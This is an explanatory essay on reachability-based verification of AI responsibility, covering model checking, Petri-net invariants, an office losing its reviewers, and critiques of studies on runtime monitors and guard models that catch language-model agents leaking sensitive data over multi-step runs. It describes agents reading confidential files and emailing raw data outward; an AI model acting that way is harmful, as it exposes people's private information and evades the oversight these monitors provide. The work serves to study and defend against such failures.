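# Verifying AI responsibility across all reachable execution paths

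## What does it mean to check every reachable path?

Reachability analysis is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. An analyst builds a model of the system, works out every situation it could get into, and checks whether any of them are prohibited by its designers. Chip makers and railway companies have used formal verification for decades. Basir (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* that a system acts responsibly only if none of its possible runs leads to an unacceptable state.

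### An agent with two permitted actions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking one action after another without a person approving each. The agent may read a confidential file, which some of its tasks require, and may email people outside the company. The company objects only to the agent sending an outside email after it has read the file, since the email might include the file's contents. This example adapts one from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), in which a system for running other people's code refuses to send messages once that code has read a file.

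A *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that the model records at one moment. This model records two yes/no facts, so it has four states.

| State | Has the agent read the file? | Has an email gone out since the reading? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | acceptable; the agent starts here |
| B | yes | no | acceptable |
| C | yes | yes | forbidden |
| D | no | yes | forbidden (and self-contradictory) |

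A *step* is a single move that the model permits, here a read or a send. Some steps change the state and others leave it as it was:

```
A --read--> B --send--> C          D (no step leads here)

send at A: stay at A
read at B: stay at B
read or send at C: stay at C
```

An *execution path*, or trajectory, is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a permitted step. An agent that sends two emails and then reads the file follows the path A, A, A, B. A state is *reachable* if it lies on at least one path from an allowed starting state, so A, B and C are reachable and D is not. The *admissible set* contains the states the company accepts, which are A and B. Every other state is forbidden.

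Both actions are harmless from the starting state, A. Sending email leaves the agent in A, and reading the file takes it to B. A check that covers only whether the agent may read the file and whether it may send email approves both. But if the agent reads the file and then sends email, it reaches C, where information has leaked. If it sends first and then reads, it ends in B and nothing has leaked.

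The result depends on what the model records. If the second fact had been only whether the agent had sent an email, both orders would have ended in the same state, and inspecting that state could not have distinguished the leak from the harmless run. Whoever builds the model has to include in the state any part of the past that matters.

### Requirements on paths

An *invariant* is a condition that is true in every reachable state. "If an email has gone out since the reading, then the agent has read the file" is an invariant here, because it fails only in D, which is unreachable. "No email has gone out since the reading" is not an invariant, because it fails in C, which is reachable. The company can make it one only by changing the system, for instance by having the mail program block outgoing email once the agent has read the file. That removes the arrow from B to C, leaving only A and B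 reachable.

We can verify that the repair works without tracing any paths. The condition holds at the start. Reading a file sends nothing, and the mail program permits sending only before the reading, so no step can make the condition false. A condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves is an *inductive invariant*. It always holds, for the same reason that a proof by induction covers all the whole numbers. *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, 2011) gives the general method for showing that a system never leaves a safe set, which is to find a condition that all starting states satisfy, that only safe states satisfy, and that every step preserves.

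Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) explains the version that Clarke and Emerson helped to create. The letter A means "for all futures" and G means "always", so the formula AG p means that p always holds on every path. If p is "no email has gone out since the reading", then AG p is false of the original agent and true of the repaired one. The negation of AG p is EF ¬p, which means that p is false at some time on some path, so one such path is enough to prove it.

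AG p is an example of a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set P of infinite paths, the ones that meet the requirement. P is a safety property if every path σ outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. In the agent's case, the three states A, B, C determine the result, because the agent cannot unsend the email afterwards.

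A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually answers each request. Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if every finite path α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. No finite path can refute such a requirement, because even after a thousand steps of silence the agent might still answer on the next one. Adding a deadline turns the example into a safety property: "the agent answers within ten steps" is definitely violated by an eleventh step without an answer. Schneider similarly explains that "nobody waits forever" for a shared resource is not a safety property but becomes one if a maximum waiting time is fixed.

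Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification usually needs both parts. Schneider points out that removing paths from a system can never break a safety property. An agent that never does anything therefore satisfies the company's rule. If the company wants the agent to do any work, it has to specify that separately.

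### Testing, monitoring and verification

*Testing* means running the system on chosen cases and observing what happens. Suppose the company tests its original agent on fifty tasks that need the file and fifty that need email. All hundred tests pass because no task requires both actions. More tests would help, but there are 1,024 possible sequences of just ten reads and sends, and an agent that works all day takes far more than ten actions.

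*Monitoring* checks only the path being executed. A runtime monitor is a program that watches an execution and reports or blocks violations. Schneider's monitor for the read-then-send rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the agent reads a file. The "file read" state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the agent if it then tries to send. By definition, such a monitor uses only the steps taken so far and has no information about future steps or other possible runs. It can stop a leak just before it happens, but the company cannot use it to find out in advance whether the agent would ever attempt one.

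*Verification* covers all the paths of a model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to verify. For the agent, the system model lists the actions it can take and when. The environment model describes the mail server, the file store and the people who send requests. The property is AG p. If the property holds in the model, some tools also supply a proof. If it doesn't, the tool typically returns a *counterexample*, a path that breaks the property.

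For a small model, a program called a model checker can find the answer by exhaustive search. It begins with the set of starting states, {A}, and adds every state one step away, which gives {A, B}. The next round gives {A, B, C}. C is forbidden, so the search ends with the counterexample A, B, C. On the repaired agent, the round after {A, B} adds nothing new, so the search ends there. Every path, however long, stays within those two states, so a few lookups are enough to check infinitely many paths.

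A counterexample is often as useful as a proof. An engineer who receives the path "read, send" knows which arrow to remove. In Clarke and colleagues' lecture, Clarke calls counterexamples invaluable for debugging and says that some people use model checking only for them.

### Why engineers began to reason about all paths

A *reactive system* keeps up an ongoing interaction with its environment, as Manna and Pnueli's textbook on verifying such systems puts it. Examples include operating systems and the programs that control industrial plants. Many other programs compute an answer and stop, so a tester can judge them by that answer. Because reactive systems have no final answer to judge, Manna and Pnueli (1990) held that engineers should specify and analyse them by their behaviours, the sequences of states or events they generate. The office agent is also a reactive system, since it handles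 a stream of requests and replies.

Costly failures changed industrial practice more than definitions did. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong results for some divisions, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. The chip used a lookup table to divide, and Intel said a faulty script had left out five entries. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the circuitry and found 16 missing entries, only five of which cause errors. He traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

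Formal verification of arithmetic circuits has been a focus at Intel since the Pentium fault, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola, two of its engineers. Their paper *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes a method that replaces specific numbers with symbols, so that a single simulation covers a whole set of values. For the Core i7 processor, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* describes how Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues made formal verification the main check on the unit that carries out the chip's basic instructions, and dropped coverage-driven testing of that unit entirely. The Pentium fault depended more on rare inputs than on long sequences, but both are hard to test for the same reason, which is that testers may never try the case that fails.

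Railways adopted formal proof in a similar way. At the end of the 1980s, the Paris transport operator RATP introduced SACEM, a computerised speed-protection system for trains. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that on-site trials revealed unsafe behaviour after validation was complete. Experts then applied formal proof to the software by hand and fixed safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed.

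For the driverless Line 14, which opened in 1998, the operator required proof from the start. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety-critical software generated 27,800 separate statements to prove, more than 90 per cent of which were proved automatically. The engineers ran no unit tests on those components, but they still tested the assembled system. Bonvoisin, who headed the responsible division at RATP, adds that the software had run for eighteen years without needing a modification. This is the operator's assessment of its own policy, but such a long record is hard to dismiss.

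Verification is now also routine for interlockings, the systems that set signals and switches so that trains cannot collide. Early on, engineers checked the invariant that two opposing signals are never green at the same time.

Signals are either green or not, but trains and aircraft also move. A *hybrid system* combines continuous change, such as motion, with discrete switches, such as changes of mode. Alur's standard example is a thermostat with two modes, on and off, and a temperature T. While the heater is on, the temperature obeys

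dT/dt = k(70 − T)

so it climbs quickly when the room is cold and ever more slowly as it nears 70 degrees. From 68 degrees upwards the thermostat may switch to off. For two aircraft under a collision-avoidance protocol, the corresponding question is whether their distance always stays above a threshold. Researchers have verified protocols of that kind, but in 2011 Alur still described the embedded-software industry's involvement as limited to exploratory projects, in contrast to Intel's investment in hardware proofs.

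### Abstraction and over-approximation

A program can list the agent's states one by one, but not a thermostat's, because a temperature can take infinitely many values. Oded Maler's tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes how to compute with whole sets of states instead, which can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations.

Engineers also replace the system with an *abstraction*, a simpler model that stands in for it during verification. For this to be legitimate, Clarke and colleagues require each real state to correspond to an abstract state with the same relevant facts, the real starting state to correspond to the abstract one, and every real step to have an abstract counterpart. Anything that holds on all paths of the abstraction then holds on all paths of the real system. A property can still fail on the abstraction but hold on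 the real system, because the abstraction may contain paths that the real system lacks. A counterexample that uses such a path is *spurious*, and engineers usually respond by adding detail to the abstraction and trying again.

An *over-approximation* is a computed set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. In the thermostat example, suppose k = 0.2 per minute, the room starts at 60 degrees, the heater stays on for six minutes, and the temperature must not exceed 71. Between 60 and 70 degrees, the equation gives a heating rate of 0 to 2 degrees per minute. If an analyst keeps only those bounds and discards the equation, the computed range for the temperature after six minutes is 60 to 72 degrees. That range includes forbidden values, so the analysis raises an alarm.

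The alarm is false, since the exact equation gives about 67 degrees after six minutes and never passes 70. Alur describes how to remove it by splitting the temperature range and bounding each part separately. The rate lies between 1 and 2 below 65 degrees, and between 0 and 1 above 65. These bounds put the temperature after six minutes between 65 and 68.5, which is too low to raise the alarm.

Both calculations overestimate the set of reachable states. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, neither does the true set, and this proves that the system can't reach one. Testing underestimates the set because it covers only the runs that someone tried. A violation found in a test is real, but passing every test doesn't rule out violations in other runs.

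Over-approximation can produce so many false alarms that the method is useless. An environment model can also be an over-approximation, if it permits more behaviour than the world contains. Seshia and colleagues note that engineers usually accept this for device drivers, whose surroundings are well defined. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect such a model to generate too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

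## What does it mean to define responsibility as reachability?

Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published this definition in January 2026, a month after proposing a more modest way to govern AI systems. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, described six layers of controls to keep a deployed system within limits that society has set. The system here is more than the AI model. In a hospital that uses AI for triage, it includes the clinicians who read the model's recommendations and the hospital's rules for following them. The layers are:

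1. *Value grounding*: translating values such as fairness into measurable limits.
2. *Socio-technical impact modelling*: tracing how the system may change people and institutions, and how those changes may affect the system in turn.
3. *Design-time safeguards*: building the limits into the model, its data and its interface, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a person.
4. *Behavioural feedback interfaces*: showing users how certain the system is, and tracking how often they accept its output without review.
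5. *Continuous social auditing*: measuring the deployed system and triggering corrections.
6. *Governance and stakeholder inclusion*: giving review boards and affected groups authority over thresholds, appeals and rollbacks.

The aim is to keep the system in an admissible region, which Basir defines by four limits. A governing body chooses each threshold τ.

```
fairness drift        ≤ τ₁
autonomy              ≥ τ₂
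cognitive burden      ≤ τ₃
explanation clarity   ≥ τ₄
```

Fairness drift is the distance between the system's current predictions for a demographic group and its predictions for that group at a baseline date, so a system that was unfair at the baseline and has not changed since has no drift. Autonomy is the share of decisions that a person had a real chance to review, override or contest. Cognitive burden combines users' scores on NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, with the time they spend on switching and on explanations. Explanation clarity is users' average score for understanding the explanations.

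Basir's illustrative scorecard has an autonomy threshold of 0.80. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 triage decisions, and 250 go through without any such chance. Autonomy is then 0.75, so the system has left the admissible region. The hospital might respond by restoring an earlier version of the model or sending more cases to clinicians. Basir calls this arrangement a monitoring-and-intervention envelope and disclaims any "formal invariance guarantees under all disturbances".

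In the January paper, Basir requires such a guarantee to hold even while the system learns and people adapt to it. The hospital would fail this requirement even if it restored autonomy to 0.85 the next day, because its system was able to leave the region.

To make the demand precise, Basir models the AI system and the surrounding institution as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A distribution of tokens is called a marking, and responsibility requires that no forbidden marking be reachable. The six layers carry over to this model. Value grounding becomes the choice of forbidden markings, safeguards become restrictions on how tokens move, auditing becomes a numerical measure of how close the system is to a forbidden marking, and governance becomes the authority to redraw the net.

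### How a Petri net works

Carl Adam Petri introduced Petri nets in his 1962 doctoral dissertation. Murata's 1989 tutorial *Petri Nets* defines a net by a set of *places*, a set of *transitions*, arrows called *arcs* that connect places to transitions or transitions to places, a whole-number *weight* on each arc, and a starting *marking*. Places hold tokens, which can stand for resources, people or accumulated events. The marking is the state of the net.

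A transition can fire if every place with an arc into it holds at least as many tokens as that arc's weight. When it fires, it removes that many tokens from each of these places and adds tokens to the places its outgoing arcs lead to, again according to the arcs' weights. Murata's example is the reaction that makes water, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, starting with two hydrogen tokens and two oxygen tokens. The transition removes two hydrogen tokens and one oxygen token and adds two water tokens. One oxygen token remains, but the transition cannot fire again because there is no hydrogen left.

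This rule does not determine when a transition fires, or which fires first when several can. A transition that can fire may never do so. Reachability in a Petri net therefore covers every order of events that the token counts permit.

### An office that loses its reviewers

Basir's main example of an institution at risk is a public agency that scores cases with AI. The net below is a much smaller version with numbers added. It has three places: D counts recent occasions on which an officer deferred to the AI's recommendation, R measures the agency's formal reliance on the AI, and O counts the reviewers who oversee decisions. The agency starts with D = 0, R = 0 and O = 3.

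| Transition | Tokens removed | Tokens added | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | none | one D | an officer follows the AI's recommendation |
| Codify | two D | one R | the agency writes the habit into its procedures |
| Cut | one R and one O | one R | a manager removes a reviewer because the AI seems reliable |

"Cut" returns the R token, so it needs some reliance but doesn't use it up. The agency forbids any marking with R at least 1 and O equal to 0, since it would then depend on the AI with nobody left to review it. Six steps lead to such a marking:

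```
            D   R   O
start       0   0   3
defer       1   0   3
defer       2   0   3
codify      0   1   3
cut         0   1   2
cut         0   1   1
cut         0   1   0    forbidden
```

There is no shorter path, because removing three reviewers takes three cuts, and the first cut requires a unit of reliance, which takes two deferrals and a codification to create.

The agency can repair the net by adding a place K that starts with two permits and requiring "cut" to take one permit each time it fires. At the start, O − K = 3 − 2 = 1. Every cut lowers both O and K by one, and the other transitions change neither, so O − K always equals 1. K can't fall below zero, so O can't fall below 1, and the forbidden marking is now unreachable. This proof uses the same kind of inductive invariant as the one for the email agent.

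Nobody has to guess the number of permits. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, showed how to calculate it, along with the arcs, for any requirement that a weighted sum of token counts must not exceed some limit b. The method adds a place whose tokens measure the remaining room:

permits = b − weighted sum

Each transition must then change the number of permits by the opposite of its effect on the sum. For the office, "O is at least 1" is the same as "−O is at most −1", so the number of permits is −1 + O. This number starts at 2 and each cut lowers it by one, just as in place K. With many requirements, the calculation takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

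The same method works for one of Basir's examples of a forbidden condition, in which reliance exceeds review capacity. If one unit of reliance corresponds to one reviewer, the requirement is that R − O is at most 0. The new place starts with three permits, and each "codify" or "cut" move uses one, so the agency can formalise its reliance or reduce its staff only three times in total.

Yamalidou and colleagues proved that their controllers block only what the requirements rule out. But their construction assumes that the controller can block every transition, which real institutions often can't do. They discuss a maze in which a cat and a mouse must never share a room. The controller cannot lock the door the cat uses between two of the rooms, so it has to treat those rooms as one and admit only one animal to the pair. If a finance ministry could dismiss the agency's reviewers without a permit,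 the agency would face a similar problem. A single unit of reliance would be enough for all three cuts to go ahead, so the agency would have to block "codify" altogether.

The permits don't limit D, because "defer" removes no tokens and can fire any number of times. The repaired office can therefore have one reviewer and a million deferrals and still satisfy the rule. If the agency considers that unacceptable, it needs a separate rule to forbid it.

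### The two theorems

Basir states two theorems about responsibility in this sense. One is that a system is responsible if and only if no forbidden state is reachable. This follows almost directly from the definitions of a responsible system and a reachable state. The theorem justifies checking one set of states instead of every path, as with the email agent, but it gives no independent reason to define responsibility this way.

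The Petri-net version also contains a small error. Basir selects the forbidden markings from the reachable ones, then requires that none of them be reachable, so the requirement can be met only if there are no forbidden markings. Selecting them from all possible markings fixes this.

The other theorem is more ambitious. It is that if a forbidden state is reachable, neither the system's objectives nor later governance can rule out the violation. The sketch of the proof works only if the chance of taking the bad path does not shrink too fast as the system runs. Let p₁ be the chance of a violation at the first step, p₂ the chance at the second step if none has happened yet, and so on. The probability that a violation never happens is

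(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every p is below 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. It does so when the chance is a constant 0.1% per step. The probability of a violation is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, within 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% within 10,000. If the chance instead starts at 0.05% and halves at each step, the sum is only 0.1%, so the probability of a violation is about 0.1% even if the system runs forever.

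Some cases fall in between. If the chance of a violation at step t is 0.1% divided by t, the sum of these chances still grows without limit, and a violation is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the system would need around 10³⁰⁰ steps to reach a 50% chance of a violation.

Which case applies depends on the institution. The chance of a violation might stay constant in an office where the same budget pressure returns every year, and shrink in one that tightens its procedures after each near miss. The theorem could also be read as the weaker claim that a reachable violation always remains possible. This holds in the halving case too, but it is again close to a restatement, and an agency might reasonably accept a total risk of 0.1%.

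The theorem also depends on what Basir includes in a system's "execution semantics", the rules that determine which steps it can take. Suppose the company with the email agent leaves its mail program unchanged and instead trains the agent until it never sends an email after reading the confidential file. If the execution semantics cover only what the software permits, the leak is still reachable. But if they also include the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, no path leads to the leak. In that case, training towards an objective has ruled out the violation, contrary to the theorem.

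Basir seems to intend the narrower meaning. In the January paper, learning "selects among enabled transitions", and rewards change which paths the system prefers. With that meaning, the theorem is true but fairly trivial, because choosing between paths can't remove any. There is still a good practical reason to leave the policy out, because it is hard to confirm that a large neural network will never choose a particular action, and retraining may change its behaviour. A block in the mail program works regardless of what the agent has learned.

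Governance creates a similar difficulty because Basir allows a governing body to change the net. If the agency's board removes "cut" from the original net while one reviewer is left, that later intervention prevents the violation. The theorem holds only if the model excludes such interventions.

If the model includes them, it has to include bad interventions as well. Suppose the board can issue extra permits whenever it likes. After two cuts it issues a new permit, and a third cut leaves no reviewers. O − K is no longer always 1, because issuing a permit raises K without raising O. The invariant would still hold if the board could issue a permit only when it hired a reviewer, since that would raise both by one. A proof about the net therefore has to cover the rules for changing it, or it stops applying when the net is next revised.

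### Why Petri nets?

Basir allows that other formalisms could support the definition, but argues that Petri nets suit it best. A suitable formalism should represent processes that run at the same time, represent accumulation, allow analysis of which states are reachable, and treat forbidden states as absolutely forbidden, whatever their benefits. Basir holds that Petri nets meet all four criteria, and that most alternatives meet at most two without substantial additions.

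One alternative is the *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Basir objects that these models handle accumulation awkwardly, and that designers usually discourage bad outcomes with low rewards, which leaves those outcomes reachable.

Petri nets and Markov decision processes differ less than this suggests. A Petri net has no memory beyond its current marking either. The office net keeps track of deferrals only because it has a place for them, and a Markov decision process can include the same count as a variable, as Basir acknowledges. The designer of the process can also exclude actions, and making "cut" unavailable when one reviewer remains has the same effect as the permits. If every transition in a Petri net fires after a random, exponentially distributed delay, the net becomes a Markov process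 whose states are the markings.

Basir's objection to temporal logic is that it describes paths without generating them, so it needs a separate model of the system. That is correct, but it's a reason to combine temporal logic with Petri nets, which researchers have done for decades. Esparza and Nielsen (2024), in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, survey which questions about Petri nets an algorithm can answer, including questions in various temporal logics. The agency's rule is easy to write in the notation introduced earlier:

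AG ¬(R ≥ 1 and O = 0)

Temporal logic can also express requirements that a list of forbidden markings cannot, such as the liveness property that the agency eventually hears every appeal.

Basir thinks hybrid automata work well when the dangers are geometric, as when two vehicles come too close, but that the important quantities in institutions are discrete counts. A backlog of cases is a count, but Basir's examples also include the fraction of data shaped by earlier outputs and the rate at which a platform amplifies content. The four signals in the 2025 paper are also mostly distances, shares and averages, which a net with ordinary tokens can represent only by rounding.

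A notebook that Ink and Switch hosts for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, describes a variant of Petri nets that can handle continuous quantities. Its tokens carry data that can change continuously according to differential equations with random noise, and its transitions can fire after random delays. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed this variant at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. A plain Petri net cannot provide such an estimate because it contains no probabilities or durations.

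Such additions make a net harder to analyse. The notebook's exhaustive checks work only if the net has finitely many states, and extending formal guarantees to continuous and random models is still an open problem. Murata describes the same trade-off and warns that even modest systems tend to produce Petri nets too large to analyse.

Basir's list of possible safeguards includes *inhibitor arcs*, which let a transition fire only when a certain place is empty. Murata notes that these give Petri nets the power of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can decide reachability for all nets with inhibitor arcs. There is one for ordinary nets, but it can require an extremely large amount of computation.

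Petri nets have two advantages for Basir's purpose. They show parallel processes directly, and an analyst can often derive an invariant such as O − K = 1 from the arcs without listing any markings. These are good reasons to choose them for some institutions, but Basir's claim that they are the "minimal" formalism for such failures is too strong.

### The traffic and risk-scoring cases

Basir applies the approach to two larger cases. One is a city where a controller adjusts traffic lights to congestion. Drivers change their routes in response, and the controller learns from traffic patterns it helped to create. The city comes to rely on the controller and reduces manual oversight. The net has places for queues, the signal policy, institutional reliance, the capacity to give emergency vehicles priority, drivers' adaptation and accumulated data. A marking is forbidden if queues and reliance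 are both above their thresholds and emergency capacity is below its threshold.

The other case is a public agency that uses risk scores for decisions such as welfare eligibility or parole. Officers are free to override the scores, but deferring is quicker, and it also becomes safer once supervisors treat the scores as standard practice. The agency writes the scores into its procedures and moves staff away from reviews. Its decisions also determine whom it investigates, and the results of those investigations become training data for the next version of the model. Eventually people keep the formal right to appeal but can't use it in practice, although no one has broken a rule.

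Both accounts plausibly describe how oversight could erode, but they lack the details needed to serve as examples of verification. Basir specifies no arc weights or starting marking for either net and gives the traffic thresholds as letters without values. In the traffic case, none of the six transitions represents a vehicle joining or leaving a queue, even though the forbidden markings depend on queue lengths. Basir reports no reachability calculation for either case, so readers cannot determine whether the forbidden markings are reachable or whether any safeguard would exclude them.

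There is also a problem with the arcs. Basir identifies a feedback loop as the main source of danger in both cases. With the labels of the risk-scoring case, it runs as follows, with transitions in square brackets:

```
recommendation → [defer] → reliance → [reduce oversight]
    → oversight capacity → [retrain] → recommendation
```

The arc from "reduce oversight" leads into "oversight capacity", so firing this transition removes a unit of the agency's reliance and adds a unit of oversight, the opposite of what its name implies. The traffic version has the same fault, because reducing manual oversight adds to emergency capacity. Basir may have intended the arrows to mean "influences", as in a causal diagram, but arcs in a Petri net move tokens. In the office net, "cut" takes a token from O, which gives the intended effect.

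The loop by itself also cannot produce the accumulation that Basir describes. Each of its places has one arc in and one arc out, and Murata gives a theorem that the total number of tokens on such a loop never changes. Reliance could increase only by taking tokens from elsewhere in the loop. Basir mentions outside influences, such as accumulated data, and these could supply more tokens, as "defer" does in the office net. The cases would need to specify the arcs for these influences, and the arcs' weights, before anyone could check the result.

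The Safeguarded AI notebook uses a simple net with numbers to model a supplier that keeps a customer's nitrogen tank filled. The tank holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. In one version, the supplier sends 12 units whenever the level falls to 15, and the analysis shows that the tank can never get full enough to vent gas. In another version, the supplier sends a delivery each time the customer has used 8 units, which ignores the nitrogen that evaporates. If enough evaporates that the tank runs dry before the customer has used 8 units, no delivery comes and the production line stops permanently.

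## How can every step pass a check while the whole path fails?

Verifying every path takes far more work than checking each step, so Basir's definition is worth adopting only if step checks miss failures that matter. Step checks can miss such failures for three reasons.

The order of actions can matter. The office agent leaks the confidential file only if it reads first and emails second.

Small effects can also accumulate. The agency's oversight fails when the last of its three reviewers leaves, whatever order they leave in.

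Finally, a system's decisions can change the data that people later use to train or audit it. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If its model wrongly rates a group as risky, its records will contain few loans that could reveal the mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies such feedback loops by the kind of bias they affect and warns that standard evaluations usually leave out changes over time.

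### Data leaks by language-model agents

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied leaks that depend on a sequence of actions. In its opening example, an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. Each action the agent takes is a normal part of the job. It searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves them to a working file and then sends the team the raw data along with the summary.

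They wrote 40 tasks in four categories and ran each about nine times, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the agent and simulated files and tools. This produced 357 traces, or records of runs, with an average of 8.3 steps. The state of a run has three parts:

- *Data exposure*: the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
- *Tool power*: the most powerful tool it has used so far, on a four-level scale from reading files to using the network.
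- *Reversibility*: whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Three attributes with 5, 4 and 3 possible values give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. Twelve rules sort the states into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A state counts as violated if it combines sensitive data, network use and irreversibility. The rate of violations varied greatly between categories.

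| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori then built a monitor that uses the current risk level and the task's category to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. They fitted it to 285 runs and tested it on the other 72, 38 of which contained a violation. For comparison, they asked a second language model, Claude Haiku, to judge each action alone or with the three most recent actions as context. They also tried a simple filter that flags risky tools.

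| Method | Violating runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for risky tools | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Judge given one step | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Judge given three steps of context | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift monitor | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

The monitor raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, but this may not be strong evidence for following the whole run, because the task's category could explain almost all of the monitor's advantage. Across the 357 runs, flagging every data-handling and communication task before it began, and no others, would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 harmless runs (11.7%). This rule does about as well as the monitor without any information about what the agent did.

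A better test would compare violating and harmless runs within one category. Communication tasks don't allow this comparison because all of those runs contained a violation. Data handling had only 20 harmless runs, so the test set probably included about four. The monitor raised four false alarms, which is consistent with it flagging every data-handling run.

The labels are also biased towards the monitor, because they were assigned in much the same way as the monitor tracks its state. Fixed rules assigned 85% of them, and Claude Haiku assigned the rest. The rules also ignore the contents of an email. If an agent reads customer records and then sends a properly redacted summary, the rules still record a violation, and a judge that approves the email is marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks.

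The sample is also narrow. With 38 violating test runs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 83% to 99%. Runs were split into training and test sets by category and outcome, so many test runs probably repeated tasks from the training set. Claude Haiku was the only other model tested as the agent, in 19 runs. Its violation rates were similar, but both models come from the same company and worked in the same simulated environment.

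Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from how they defined the model's states. Risk levels in the fitted model never fall, "violated" is the only level a run cannot leave, and no state represents a finished task. The modelled agent therefore keeps acting forever. At the critical level, it has a 7% chance of committing a violation at each step, so its chance of avoiding one for n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

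If the model also gave an agent at the critical level a 14% chance of finishing at each step, the agent's chance of ever committing a violation would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.14), or one in three. Real agents do finish, as Dhodapkar and Pishori point out, and 171 of the runs in their study ended without a violation.

### Scoring single steps and whole runs

In an independent comparison, *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested *guards*, models that judge whether an agent's behaviour is safe, on three collections of completed runs and two of single proposed actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about equally well on both, averaging 83.0% accuracy on runs and 81.3% on actions. The guard AgentDoG fell from 74.1% on runs to 52.5% on actions, while TS-Guard, designed to judge individual actions, rose from 71.5% to 84.0%.

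A guard that judges completed runs well may therefore judge single actions poorly, and vice versa. But the results don't show that either kind of judgement is better, because the test collections differ in difficulty. Even among the three collections of completed runs, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 91.8%.

The two studies also check steps differently. SafetyDrift's basic judge receives only the current action. In Zheng and colleagues' set-up, a guard checking an action also receives the user's request and everything the agent has done so far, so it could detect that the agent read a confidential file ten steps earlier.

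The way researchers design and score such tests can also hide failures that build up over many steps. Zheng and colleagues generate their training examples from plans with exactly one designated unsafe action, and discard plans that lack one. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe only if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion. The judge has the run's history, so it can recognise a leak that depends on the order of actions. It would miss a hundred small disclosures that are harmful only together, unless a criterion covered their total.

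*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem with labelling. Its reviewers look for the earliest action in each unsafe run that would cause a concrete hazard. If they can't reliably identify that action, they keep the run's overall label but exclude the run from measurements of when a guard raises the alarm. This sensibly avoids unreliable data, but it also excludes some of the runs that would be most informative about gradual failure.

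The office agent example is enough to show, without an experiment, that checking actions in isolation can miss a leak. How often this happens in real deployments is an open question that these studies can't answer.

### Lending that is fair every year

Institutions can fail in the same way over years instead of minutes. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example. It examines how fairness rules affect the people they are meant to protect. In its simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default.

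Consider a bank that serves two groups, with average scores of 600 in group A and 700 in group B. Each year it lends to 40% of each group. Borrowers repay 60% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. The average change in a borrower's score is

A: 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15

B: 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = +52.5

Only 40% of each group borrows, so A's average score falls by 6 points a year while B's rises by 21. This assumes that repayment rates and the scores of people without loans stay constant.

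| | Lending rate, A and B | Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 40% and 40% | 594 | 721 | 127 |
| Year 2 | 40% and 40% | 588 | 742 | 154 |
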